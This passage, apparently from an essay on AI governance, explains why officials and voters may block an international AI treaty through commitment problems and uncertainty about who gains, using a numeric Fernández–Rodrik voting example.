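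The winners could in principle compensate a ruler for losing power, but they would not have to pay once the ruler had lost it. Rival states face the same commitment problem. Officials, generals or company founders whose influence depends on an AI race could block an agreement for this reason, even if it would make them richer. Drexler proposes giving them a role in the new arrangement, with defence contractors building defensive systems and intelligence agencies helping to verify them.

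A foreign threat can weaken domestic resistance to change, as when Russia's rulers became more willing to industrialise after losing the Crimean War. By the same logic, a race makes it harder for people inside a country to block AI development. Fear of the race might also help leaders overcome opponents of an agreement, but that fear would fade once the agreement began to work.

People can also reject a change because they don't know whether they will gain from it, a problem the economists Raquel Fernández and Dani Rodrik described in 1991. Suppose an AI treaty would bring 51 of a country's 100 voters a gain of 5 each and cause the other 49 a loss of 1 each. If everyone knew who would gain, the treaty would win a majority. But suppose 49 voters know that they will gain, while the other 51 know only that two of them will. Each of these 51 expects to lose about 0.76, so they vote the treaty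 down.

Uncertainty about who will win a race can help two countries reach a deal, because each wants insurance against losing. Here uncertainty makes a deal harder to reach, because the treaty is a bad gamble for most voters. The 49 sure winners could solve this by paying each of the others 1 before the vote, which would cost them just over 1 each. A promise to pay afterwards might not work, because the 51 people who had gained would then have enough votes to cancel it.
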